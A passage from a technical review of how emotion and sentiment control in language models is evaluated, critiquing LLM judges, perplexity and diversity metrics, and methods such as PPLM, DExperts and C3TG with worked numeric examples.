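Judges did best on emotions that have telltale words, such as "thank" for gratitude. On EmoBank, their valence ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67, but the correlations for arousal and dominance were only 0.19 to 0.34. Since anger and fear differ mainly in dominance, a judge may be much better at distinguishing positive from negative emotions than anger from fear.

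The correlations are low in part because each comment had few raters, which makes the human shares noisy, and because the sample deliberately included many comments on which raters disagreed. A classifier fine-tuned on GoEmotions came closer to the human ratings than any of the LLMs, but it had been trained on labels from that same dataset.

Agreement between models and people is much higher for simpler material and averaged ratings. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) had GPT-4o rate emotional words and pictures. On one set of pictures, its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. Its repeated ratings varied less than ratings from different people, so running one model many times understates how much readers differ.

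Checks on steered text also found good agreement, but they used small samples. Yong and colleagues had two graduate annotators score ten responses per emotion without knowing the model or steering condition. The annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.83 on average, and their mean score correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75. The correlation with GPT-4o was 0.89 for surprise but 0.57 for sadness. With ten responses, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the ranking of emotions by agreement is very uncertain.

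*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with one annotator 94 percent of the time on whether a concept was present. In *MetaSteer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and one postgraduate student scored 50 steered outputs, and their agreement coefficient was about 0.70.

Fluency seems harder to judge than sentiment. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) checked a judge on 100 outputs from steered diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Human annotators agreed with the judge on sentiment in 99 percent of cases, but on fluency, scored from 1 to 5, in only 73 percent. These figures may be too high, because the annotators marked whether they agreed with the judge's answer instead of giving their own.

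### When the scorer resembles the steering method

If researchers use the same classifier to steer text toward joy and to measure joy, every text it wrongly labels as joyful counts as a success. The steering also makes such texts more common. *Mix and Match* (2022) acknowledges that a method will score well on the classifier it samples from, so it also reports results from an external classifier.

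An external classifier solves the problem only if it makes different mistakes from the internal one. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) found that internal and external sentiment classifiers gave similar results. This is mildly reassuring, but both were trained on movie reviews and could make the same mistakes. It can also be unclear which classifier produced a published score. When *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) repeated an earlier evaluation, the paper and its published script differed on how to score toxicity.

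The overlap can be less obvious with LLM judges. *MetaSteer* notes that in steering research the same frontier model often generates and evaluates the outputs. Yong and colleagues derived their steering vectors from responses to a prompt that asked for "emotion words, descriptive phrases, figurative language". They kept only responses that scored well with an LLM judge, whose scoring guide also rewards emotional language and figurative expressions. The final evaluation used the same scale. A high score therefore shows that steering reproduced this vivid style, but not that readers would find the text sadder or more joyful.

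A second LLM is only a partial check, since both models may give higher scores to explicit emotion. For sadness, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.66 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at 0.57 with the human scores.

### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

The usual automatic stand-in for fluency is perplexity. A scoring model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens,

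$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from. Here are three continuations of "The train was", with invented probabilities:

| Continuation | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| late again this morning | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 | 10.0 |
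| wheezing like a grandfather | 0.001, 0.1, 0.2, 0.005 | 56.2 |
| late late late late | 0.2, 0.01, 0.5, 0.9 | 5.8 |

In the first row, the probabilities multiply to 0.0001. The fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse, 10. Perplexity is best for the broken continuation and worst for the liveliest. If the model kept repeating "late" with a probability of 0.9 each time, the perplexity would fall toward 1.1.

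In practice, lower perplexity does not always mean more fluent text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured the perplexity of steered text and found that it did not match coherence, probably because highly repetitive text is easy to predict. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 40.0 for human writing and 30.2 for machine writing, so using perplexity to measure fluency would rank the human writing as less fluent.

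Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, report that short texts tend to have higher perplexity and that punctuation can change it considerably. So if steering toward anger produces shorter answers with more exclamation marks, perplexity may change even if readers find the text just as fluent.

Methods that change the logits also inherently raise perplexity somewhat. *Look It Up* (2026) studies watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in text by raising the scores of selected tokens. This pushes the model away from its most likely tokens, and median perplexity rose from 4.22 to 9.58. The researchers say they report perplexity "only because it is customary". Emotion steering also favours tokens that the base model considers less likely, so a rise in perplexity may partly reflect the intended change.

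Perplexity depends on which model scores the text. If the base model scores its own steered output, perplexity measures how far the text departs from what that model usually writes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered small chat models along directions linked to themes such as philosophy and AI self-description. When they scored the output with the unsteered model, they found recipes full of placeholder codes that a standard check for broken text mostly missed. But this scoring also penalised real changes of style, which emotion steering should produce.

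Using a separate scoring model reduces this problem. *Attribute Alignment* generates text with GPT-2 medium and scores it with GPT-2 large, though two models from the same family probably assign similar probabilities to text. Perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable, partly because models split text into tokens differently. A text with a total log-probability of −20 has a perplexity of 7.4 if it is split into ten tokens and 12.2 if it is split into eight.

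Human ratings of fluency can diverge from perplexity, as they did for PPLM, so neither can simply replace the other.

### Diversity within a text and across a set

Dist-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the number of words. Dist-1 counts single words, Dist-2 counts pairs and Dist-3 counts triples. Take three texts of nine words each:

| Text | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
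| the train was late and the bus was late | 6/9 = 0.67 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| late late late late late late late late late | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| ticket gravel sings otherwise beneath mustard oblige timetable moons | 9/9 = 1.00 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

The gibberish gets the highest scores possible for a nine-word text. Some researchers divide by the number of n-word sequences instead, which would give the gibberish 1.00 in every column, so researchers need to report which version they use.

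Results in *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) show that diversity and perplexity scores can be hard to interpret. When the models were steered toward positive sentiment, PPLM had the highest diversity, with a Dist-3 of 0.89, but also a perplexity of 114. Ordinary prompt tuning had a perplexity of 38 and the lowest Dist-3, 0.73. These two scores don't show whether PPLM's text was richer or merely more disjointed. Sampling settings such as top-k also affect both scores.

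Low Dist-1 is still a useful warning of broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a common check that flags a word repeated six times in a row, a long run of one character, or an almost empty answer. At one steering strength it flagged nothing, even though Dist-1 had fallen to 0.46 of its unsteered level. Only 12 of 96 texts met a stricter standard (no repeated five-word sequence and a Dist-1 above 0.60), compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Many of the steered texts that failed repeated phrases about pondering the nature of self-examination.

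Dist-n can be calculated for one text or for a whole set, and the results can be very different. If a model writes a sentence with no repeated words twice, each copy has a Dist-1 of 1.00, but the pair scores 0.50. Pooling texts also makes the score depend on the amount of text, because common words recur however varied the texts are. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures diversity within single texts separately from diversity across the set. For single texts it uses MTLD, roughly the number of words a text can run before its vocabulary becomes too repetitive.

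One measure of diversity across a set of texts is the compression ratio, which is the set's original size divided by its compressed size. Programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so more repetitive text tends to have a higher ratio. If a hundred angry stories take up 30,000 bytes and compress to 7,500, the ratio is 4. A more varied hundred of the same size might compress only to 12,000, for a ratio of 2.5.

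*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) uses this convention, in which a higher ratio means more repetition. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* inverts the ratio, so a higher value means less repetition.

Compression is fast, but it detects only repeated strings. It misses repetition when the same story is retold in different words, and it makes gibberish look diverse because gibberish compresses badly. Gzip also searches only about the previous 32 kilobytes for repeats, so the order of the texts can affect the ratio in a large set. A variant in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compresses the sequence of parts of speech instead of the words, so it can detect that "The clerk shrugged" and "The guard yawned" have the same structure.

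Embedding distance comes closer to comparing meanings. An encoder turns each text into a vector $e_i$, and for $n$ texts the score is the average distance over all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If three stories have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and their mean, $D$, is 0.3. Two stories about late trains would probably be close even if they shared no phrases. But the encoder also responds to tone, so a hundred angry stories may be close partly because they are all angry. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 4,950 for a hundred texts to 499,500 for a thousand. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses the compression ratio because several pairwise measures were too slow even for a few hundred texts.

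### Similarity to the unsteered answer

To check whether steering has kept the content, researchers often compare the steered answer with the unsteered one using the same kind of cosine. Yong and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging over eight emotions:

| Control strength | Emotion score | Similarity to unsteered answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 |
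| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 |

Similarity has to fall somewhat if the emotion changes, because the encoder represents tone as well as content. Suppose content accounts for 80 percent of a vector's squared length and tone for the other 20 percent. If steering leaves the content part unchanged and rotates the tone part by 90 degrees, the cosine drops to 0.80. A similarity of 0.80 can therefore occur without any loss of content, but it doesn't prove that the content was preserved. An answer that kept the tone but changed an important fact might score higher.

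The starting value of 1.000 is also misleading, since it comes from comparing an answer with itself. The model samples its answers at random, so two unsteered answers to the same question would usually differ, and their average similarity is the proper baseline. If that baseline were 0.92, ordinary sampling variation would explain the drop at strength 5.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test must use the same prompts, sampling settings, scoring model and number of outputs for each condition. The number of outputs matters because diversity measured across a set of texts depends on how many texts are in the set.

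Text length also needs care because it affects perplexity, Dist-n and compression. *SPA* (2026), a study of rewriting articles as training data, drops texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100 before measuring diversity. This makes the scores comparable, but in a steering experiment, dropping short texts could hide a failure if strong steering produced many very short answers. Deshpande and colleagues also shorten texts for their set-level scores, but they report length separately as a result. They generate 256 tokens per answer because some failures appear only in longer texts, and most earlier studies stopped before 128.

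Emotion and quality need separate scores. Deshpande and colleagues use a model to rate coherence separately, because toxicity would lower an answer's general quality score. Anger could lower that score in the same way.

Combined scores can hide the trade-off between emotion and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores target expression, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2 and, as one of its measures, takes their harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 in any order, so a fluent answer with faint emotion can get the same combined score as a clumsy answer with strong emotion.

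The same study shows why testing at a single control strength is not enough to compare methods. It compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 assorted concepts, not specifically emotions. For most adjustable methods, it tried 14 strengths and plotted the average of eleven side effects against how clearly the concept came through. Some activation methods had beaten prompting on an older combined score, but on the full curves, none expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

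A curve also lets readers compare methods at the same level of emotion. If one method makes 60 percent of its texts joyful and another 90 percent, the first may look more fluent only because it changed less. It is more useful to compare them at a level both can reach, such as 60 percent, with human readers confirming that the texts are equally joyful.

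## Experiments with word lists, classifiers and small expert models

Language models from 2017 to 2021 mostly continued the text of an instruction such as "make it angrier" rather than following it. Researchers therefore controlled emotion by changing the next-token probabilities, or the activations behind them, using emotion word lists, classifiers or small extra language models. Much of the field has since moved to instructions and steering vectors, but the older experiments are still useful because several measured fluency, diversity and either emotion or sentiment on the same texts.

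### Affect-LM

Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues (2017), in *Affect-LM*, used an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads text one word at a time and that transformers such as GPT-2 soon replaced. They trained it on 11,700 telephone conversations between strangers, so it was much narrower than a modern pre-trained model. An ordinary LSTM gives each word $i$ a score that depends on the context $c$. Affect-LM adds a term for the emotion $e$:

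$$\text{score}(i) = U_i\cdot f(c) + b_i + \beta\, V_i\cdot g(e)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the outputs of two networks, $U_i$ and $V_i$ are vectors learned for each word, $b_i$ reflects how common the word is, and β is the control strength. The emotion input has five yes-or-no values, one each for positive emotion, anger, sadness, anxiety and negative emotion in general. During training, these values come from checking the preceding text against a dictionary of emotion words, but the user can set them directly during generation.

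Once the user has chosen an emotion, $V_i\cdot g(e)$ is a fixed number for each word, so the word gets the same bonus in every context. Suppose "hate" has a value of 1.5, all other words have 0, and the probability of "hate" without control is 0.0005. Its probability rises to about 0.002 at β = 1 and about 0.47 at β = 5. The bonus doesn't shrink after the model writes "hate". The context still affects the score, but the context's influence doesn't grow with β.

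Ghosh and colleagues recognised that an infinite β would produce only emotion words, with no grammar. Repetition starts at much lower settings. When Singh and colleagues set sadness to 5, one sample ended up repeating "lose feelings feelings and feelings and feelings".

Ghosh and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the sentences for emotion and grammar on seven-point scales, with two raters per sentence. Grammar ratings fell significantly as β rose in every category except anger. The drop was significant only at the highest β for positive and generally negative sentences, and at the two highest for sad and anxious sentences. The abstract's description of the sentences as natural-looking "without sacrificing grammatical correctness" is fair for moderate values of β but not for the whole range.

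Raters couldn't reliably tell Affect-LM's angry sentences from sad or anxious ones, which weakens its result for anger. The model had made the text negative without making it specifically angry.

The researchers also report a slightly lower perplexity than an ordinary LSTM's, averaging 72.5 against 74.0 over four collections of speech. But this measures how well the model predicted human speech when it took the emotion from the preceding words, so it doesn't measure the fluency of generated sentences.

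### Weighted decoding

Weighted decoding applies a similar bonus to a pre-trained model without retraining it. Dathathri and colleagues tested two versions as baselines for PPLM. To control topic, they multiplied the probability of every word on a topic list by eleven, then rescaled the probabilities. To control sentiment, they multiplied each token's probability by a classifier's score for the text so far plus that token, which applies the conditioning formula with λ = 1 one token at a time.

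The sentiment version had almost no effect. Human readers found the target sentiment in 18.9 percent of its texts, compared with 19.3 percent for unmodified GPT-2. This is probably because the classifier averages its input over the whole text, so one more token barely changes the score. If "lovely" scores 0.55 and "awful" scores 0.52, multiplying each word's probability by its score leaves their relative odds nearly unchanged.

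Weighted decoding also had a lower perplexity than GPT-2 (31.7 against 42.1). This may have little to do with sentiment, because the researchers sampled from the five most probable tokens for weighted decoding and the ten most probable for GPT-2.

### How PPLM works

PPLM changes what the model has stored about the preceding text. For each earlier token, every layer of a transformer keeps two vectors, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, it uses the keys to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token and the values to take information from them. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through these stored keys and values, $H_t$.

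To write one token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 computes its normal next-token probabilities, $p$.
2. Instead of drawing a token, PPLM feeds the whole distribution back into the model as a blend of possible next tokens. The attribute classifier then scores the result, for example for positive sentiment.
3. PPLM calculates the gradient of that score, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored keys and values would raise it fastest.
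4. It moves the keys and values a short way in that direction. A KL term in the same calculation pulls the new next-token probabilities back toward the old ones.
5. After three to ten such moves, GPT-2 computes new probabilities, $\tilde p$, from the shifted history.
6. PPLM mixes the new probabilities with the old ones and draws a token.

Leaving out the KL term, each move is

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)}{\lVert\nabla \log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

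where $\Delta H_t$ is the total shift so far, α is the step size and γ controls how far the formula evens out large and small gradients. The step size acts as the control strength.

The last step mixes the updated and original probabilities using a weighted geometric mean, $\tilde p^{\,g}p^{\,1-g}$, with $g$ usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the gradient raises the probability of a strange word from 0.0001 to 0.5 and leaves an ordinary word at 0.2. The strange word is then two and a half times as likely as the ordinary one. Mixing with $g$ = 0.9 gives them values of about 0.21 and 0.20 before rescaling, so the strange word is only slightly more likely. Mixing therefore limits the probability of words that are very improbable under the base model, even when the classifier's gradient raises them sharply.

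PPLM can also generate several complete texts and select one. It first discards the most repetitive texts, using the average of Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, and then keeps the one with the highest classifier score. This ranking can be used without the gradient, so the effects of the two can be measured separately.

### What PPLM's gradient cost

Dathathri and colleagues tested control of positive and negative sentiment in a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used a single-layer classifier trained on movie reviews. They generated 90 texts with each version of the method, from 15 prompts such as "The chicken" and "The country". Three annotators rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

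| Version | Target sentiment, human readers | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Fluency, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 42.1 | 0.37 | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 41.5% | 44.6 | 0.37 | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 39.6% | 41.8 | 0.33 | 2.79 |
| Gradient and ranking | 73.7% | 46.6 | 0.36 | 3.29 |

The gradient alone doubled the share of texts with the target sentiment but lowered fluency by 0.75 points. If the reported standard deviations describe individual texts, that drop is more than four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perplexity hardly changed, so a study that measured fluency only by perplexity would have missed the drop.

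Ranking alone is a limited form of the write-and-discard procedure, since it keeps only texts that unmodified GPT-2 wrote. It achieved about the same accuracy as the gradient, with no loss of fluency. At that level of sentiment control, therefore, the gradient's loss of fluency came from shifting the keys and values, not from the sentiment itself.

Combining the two gave much better control than either alone. Fluency also recovered to 3.29, presumably because ranking discarded some of the broken texts. That is still 0.25 below GPT-2, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.06 to 0.56, so 90 texts are too few to tell whether the combined method lowers fluency slightly or not at all.

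The results differed by sentiment. With the gradient alone, the share of positive texts rose from 3.7 to 41.5 percent, while their fluency fell from 3.41 to 2.74. The share of negative texts rose only from 34.8 to 37.8 percent, yet their fluency fell by more, from 3.67 to 2.84.

The evidence on diversity is harder to interpret. The gradient lowered Dist-1 from 0.37 to 0.33 in the combined results but raised it to 0.45 for both sentiments in the separate results. Pooling the two sets of texts should lower the score, but it should also do so for GPT-2, whose score is about 0.37 either way. Without an explanation for this difference, the figures don't show whether the gradient raises or lowers diversity.

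Automatic scoring also made GPT-2's uncontrolled text look closer to the target than it was. An external classifier assigned the target sentiment to 52.2 percent of GPT-2's texts, while human readers assigned it to 19.3 percent. A gap like this would be expected if the classifier had to label every text positive or negative but readers could choose neither.

Ranking worked much less well for topics. It raised the share of texts on the chosen topic only from 11.1 to 15.8 percent, while the gradient raised it to 46.9 percent and lowered fluency from 3.60 to 3.39. This fits the theory that rare attributes need many attempts, which presumably also applies to a rare emotion such as grief.

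Large steps caused repetition, which was also a problem in Affect-LM. The researchers doubled or tripled the step size to write about unlikely combinations of prompt and topic. One continuation of "The pizza" on the topic of space contained the phrase "space for an outdoor space space". The researchers found that smaller steps, or stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens, could reduce such repetition.

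### Eight emotions and an intensity setting

Singh and colleagues extended PPLM from two sentiments to Plutchik's eight emotions. They replaced the sentiment classifier with a lexicon of about 10,000 words, in which human annotators had given each word an intensity between 0 and 1 for the emotion it conveys. The user chooses an emotion and an intensity $k$, which the researchers call the knob. The gradient then lowers

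$$L = -\log \sum_{w} p(w)\,\mathcal{N}(I_w;\,k,\,\sigma^2)$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of a lexicon word, $I_w$ is its intensity and $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on the knob. Words whose intensity is close to $k$ count most. Suppose "pleasant" has a joy intensity of 0.4 and "ecstatic" has 0.95, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.2. With the knob at 0.4, "pleasant" has about 44 times the weight of "ecstatic". With the knob at 1, "ecstatic" has about 87 times the weight of "pleasant".

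The knob therefore changes which words the method steers the text towards, while the step size stays at 0.005. Setting the knob to 0 doesn't restore GPT-2, because the method still steers towards mild words for the chosen emotion. An advantage of this design is that stronger emotion doesn't require a larger shift of the activations. However, a flat fluency curve for this model and a falling one for PPLM are not directly comparable, because the researchers raised PPLM's step size until it produced random characters but never raised their own.

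To test whether readers recognised the emotions, two graduate students labelled each of 96 texts with one of the eight emotions. Their accuracy was 0.359 with the knob at 0.4, 0.344 at 0.6 and 0.281 at 1.0. Random guessing would give 0.125, so the texts did convey some of the intended emotion. But higher settings didn't make the emotion easier to recognise, and may have made it harder.

Each setting had only 32 texts, or 64 judgements from the two students. Accuracy fell from 0.359 to 0.281, or from 23 correct answers to 18, which chance could easily produce. In a separate test with joy, anger and sadness, plus a neutral option, accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.625. That test had 24 judgements at each setting, so it is also weak evidence on its own.

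The same students rated grammar on a seven-point scale. Singh and colleagues tested whether the ratings changed with the knob, summarised the p-values as "p < 0.65", and concluded that the model clearly maintains grammatical correctness. High p-values don't support that conclusion. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the knob had no effect, so a high value means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one.

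The test was probably too small to show whether grammar got worse. Each emotion had 18 sentences, three for each of six settings. If ratings within a setting have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two settings is about 1.8 points either way, so grammar could have dropped by a full point without the test detecting it.

To show that grammar was unharmed, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how large a drop would matter, say half a point, and then test enough sentences for the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit.

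A high p-value doesn't prove that the knob had no effect on grammar. If it did, the p-value of 0.639 for the perceived intensity of fear would prove that the knob had no effect on fear either. Perceived intensity changed significantly at the usual 5 percent level for only three of the eight emotions (disgust, sadness and joy), and only disgust would remain significant after correction for the 26 tests they ran.

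Grammar may well have held up, since the step size was fixed and the samples read smoothly. But if the knob hardly changed the emotion, stable grammar does not show that emotion can be strengthened without harming grammar. Singh and colleagues suggest the same when they write that the model's text seems to stay grammatical by being less emotionally intense.

### FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts

PPLM is also slow. Liu and colleagues found that it took 25.4 seconds to generate up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.09 seconds for GPT-2 alone. Three methods from 2020 and 2021 avoid gradients and change only the next-token probabilities. They differ in how they estimate whether a token makes the attribute more likely.

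FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. This directly addresses the lookahead problem, but how well it works depends on the classifier's accuracy.

GeDi gets its classifier from a language model that can write in either of two classes, such as positive and negative. If $P^+$ and $P^-$ are its probabilities for a text in each class, and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

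$$p(+\mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P^+(x_{\le t})}{P^+(x_{\le t})+P^-(x_{\le t})}$$

GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this value, raised to a power ω.

DExperts skips the conversion to a probability and works directly with the ratio between its two small models, the expert ($P^+$) and the anti-expert ($P^-$). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is positive are

$$\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)} = \frac{p(+)}{p(-)}\prod_t \frac{P^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

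so each token contributes one factor to the odds. DExperts raises that factor to the power α and multiplies the base probability by it. Taking logarithms turns this into simple arithmetic on the logits:

$$\tilde z_t = z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^+ - z_t^-)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The film was", and nothing yet suggests that it is positive or negative. These are invented probabilities for four possible next words:

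| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | GeDi, ω = 1 | DExperts, α = 1 | DExperts, α = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| good | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| long | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| dull | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |

If the two models were perfect, GeDi with ω = 1 would condition exactly. It keeps the probability of "long" at 28 percent, because a positive review can still begin that way. DExperts with α = 3.2, the strength that Liu and colleagues used, nearly rules out this fairly neutral word and makes "superb" the most likely.

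The two formulas also behave differently later in a text. Suppose the odds that the text is positive have already reached 100 to 1. Adding "dull" would lower them to about 9 to 1, so GeDi's probability that the text is positive would still be 0.90, and weighting by it with ω = 1 would change little. DExperts applies the same factors as at the start, so it keeps favouring positive words even when the text is already clearly positive. In practice the contrast is smaller, because GeDi's recommended ω is 30, and 0.90 to the power 30 is about 0.04.

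Two features of DExperts help to limit the damage to the text. It applies nucleus sampling to the base model before combining the models, which excludes words that the base model gives a very low probability. It also uses a pair of fine-tuned models and divides one's probability for each word by the other's. Both were fine-tuned on a few thousand movie reviews, which made words like "film" more likely in both, and the division removes most of that shared effect. When Liu and colleagues generated text from the positive expert alone, the output drifted toward movies, and its perplexity was 64.3.

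### The DExperts results

Liu and colleagues tested sentiment control on GPT-2 Large, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They used 5,000 neutral prompts, for which GPT-2 generated about as many positive as negative continuations. They also used 2,500 prompts that nearly always led to positive text and 2,500 that always led to negative text. They scored sentiment with a classifier and measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

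| Steering | Positive texts after neutral prompts | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 29.3 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Positive | 94.5% | 45.8 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Negative | 3.8% | 45.9 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Control was strong in both directions, perplexity rose by more than half, and Dist-n barely changed. GeDi had weaker control and higher perplexity. Its texts were 86.0 percent positive with a perplexity of 58.4 when steered toward positive sentiment, and 8.7 percent positive with a perplexity of 84.1 when steered toward negative sentiment. But GeDi's models were trained on different reviews, and its recommended settings include a penalty for repeating words, which can affect perplexity and Dist-n, so the comparison is between two complete systems and not just their formulas.

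Since perplexity rose in both directions, DExperts appears to fail the averaging test. But Liu and colleagues don't say which prompts the perplexity figures cover, so some of the increase may come from prompts that DExperts had to steer against.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and plotted sentiment against perplexity. They describe a smooth trade-off, and chose 3.2 and −3.2 because beyond those strengths sentiment increased less and less for each further loss of fluency. The prompts were the same throughout and the classifier labels every text as positive or negative, so a rise in perplexity in both directions means that the method itself raises perplexity beyond the effect of the sentiment.

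The likely cause is the high α, which favours emphatic words over ordinary ones, though errors in the two small models may also contribute. If the perplexities in the table came from neutral prompts alone, exact conditioning would give the two sentiments an average perplexity of 29.3, well below the 45.9 that DExperts produced.

Higher perplexity may not mean worse writing. When DExperts was used to write positive continuations of negative prompts, human readers preferred them to GPT-2's for both fluency and sentiment. The comparison used only 30 prompts, but it suggests that readers didn't mind the less predictable words.

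The Dist-n scores measure only part of what a user might mean by diversity. Liu and colleagues calculated them over the 25 continuations of each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so the scores could stay high even if DExperts used the same words of praise after every prompt. Each continuation was also at most 20 tokens long, which left little room for the repetition seen in Affect-LM and PPLM at high strengths.

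Dist-n also would not detect a change of content. Steering changed the claims as well as the tone in continuations of the prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from". One negative continuation read "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent and artificial", while a positive one praised automation's importance to business success.

### C3TG

In *C3TG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine expert models, classifiers and instructions in one system. It controls 17 attributes, including anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise, and they report that it improves accuracy, fluency and diversity together.

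The first phase uses versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, that the researchers fine-tuned on text with particular attributes. If $Q_i$ is the next-token distribution of the model for attribute $i$, and the user gives that attribute a weight $\lambda_i$, C3TG samples from

$$P(x) \propto \prod_i Q_i(x)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i$$

This is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from the attribute models. A token is likely under it only if all of the models give that token a reasonable probability. If two equally weighted models give a token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, its value before rescaling is only about 0.02.

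Because the exponents always add up to one, they set the balance between attributes but not their overall strength. If joy is the only attribute, weights of 0.3 and 0.9 give the same distribution. The formula also leaves out the base model, so no choice of weights restores the base model's distribution.

Control over intensity comes from the second phase. Classifiers score the text on every attribute, and C3TG calculates an "energy" to minimise:

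$$E(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,|C_i(x)-T_i| + \sum_j \beta_j\,|C_j(x)-C_j(x_{\text{prev}})|$$

$C_i$ is a classifier's score and $T_i$ is the target, such as 0.9 for joy. The first sum measures how far the text is from its targets. The second measures unwanted changes since the previous draft, with higher penalties for attributes that tend to vary with the one being adjusted. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the scores into a written instruction, such as a request to raise joy slightly while keeping the theme of courage, and the model rewrites the text. Each round has up to three rewrites, and C3TG stops when the energy is low enough or after the maximum number of rounds.

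The researchers compared C3TG with eleven other methods on two collections of stories. These are results for the shorter stories, about 50 words each, with human fluency ratings from 1 to 5:

| Method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Dist-1 / 2 / 3 | Fluency, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3TG | 90.4% | 4.0 | 0.53 / 0.74 / 0.90 | 4.53 |
| Prompting | 89.5% | 5.4 | 0.47 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 3.97 |
| Model Arithmetic | 87.5% | 11.1 | 0.37 / 0.68 / 0.81 | 3.85 |
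| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 8.5 | 0.39 / 0.68 / 0.84 | 3.82 |
| PPLM | 32.4% | 15.0 | 0.19 / 0.23 / 0.39 | 2.53 |

C3TG scores best in every column, but plain prompting is within a percentage point on accuracy and very close on Dist-2 and Dist-3. C3TG's clearest advantage is in human-rated fluency, which rewriting could plausibly improve. Its lead over prompting was larger on the second collection, where the original stories average over 700 words. There, C3TG reached 85.6 percent accuracy against 80.0 for prompting, and scored 3.88 against 3.18 for fluency.

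The very large lead over PPLM is less informative, because differences between the underlying models may account for much of it. Li and colleagues kept the older methods close to their original designs, adapting those built for one attribute to handle several.

The researchers didn't compare C3TG with uncontrolled Llama 2, so these results don't show whether emotion control reduces fluency or diversity. C3TG may be more fluent and varied than other controlled systems but less so than its own base model. The researchers also tested each method at only one setting, so the results don't show how fluency and diversity change as control gets stronger.

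It is also unclear where C3TG's accuracy comes from. Accuracy fell to 65.2 percent when Li and colleagues removed the rewriting phase, and to 59.4 percent when they removed the first phase instead. Both figures are far below the 89.5 percent for plain prompting, which uses neither phase. They attribute the second result to the lack of a good first draft, but a plain prompt apparently produces a draft that hardly needs rewriting.

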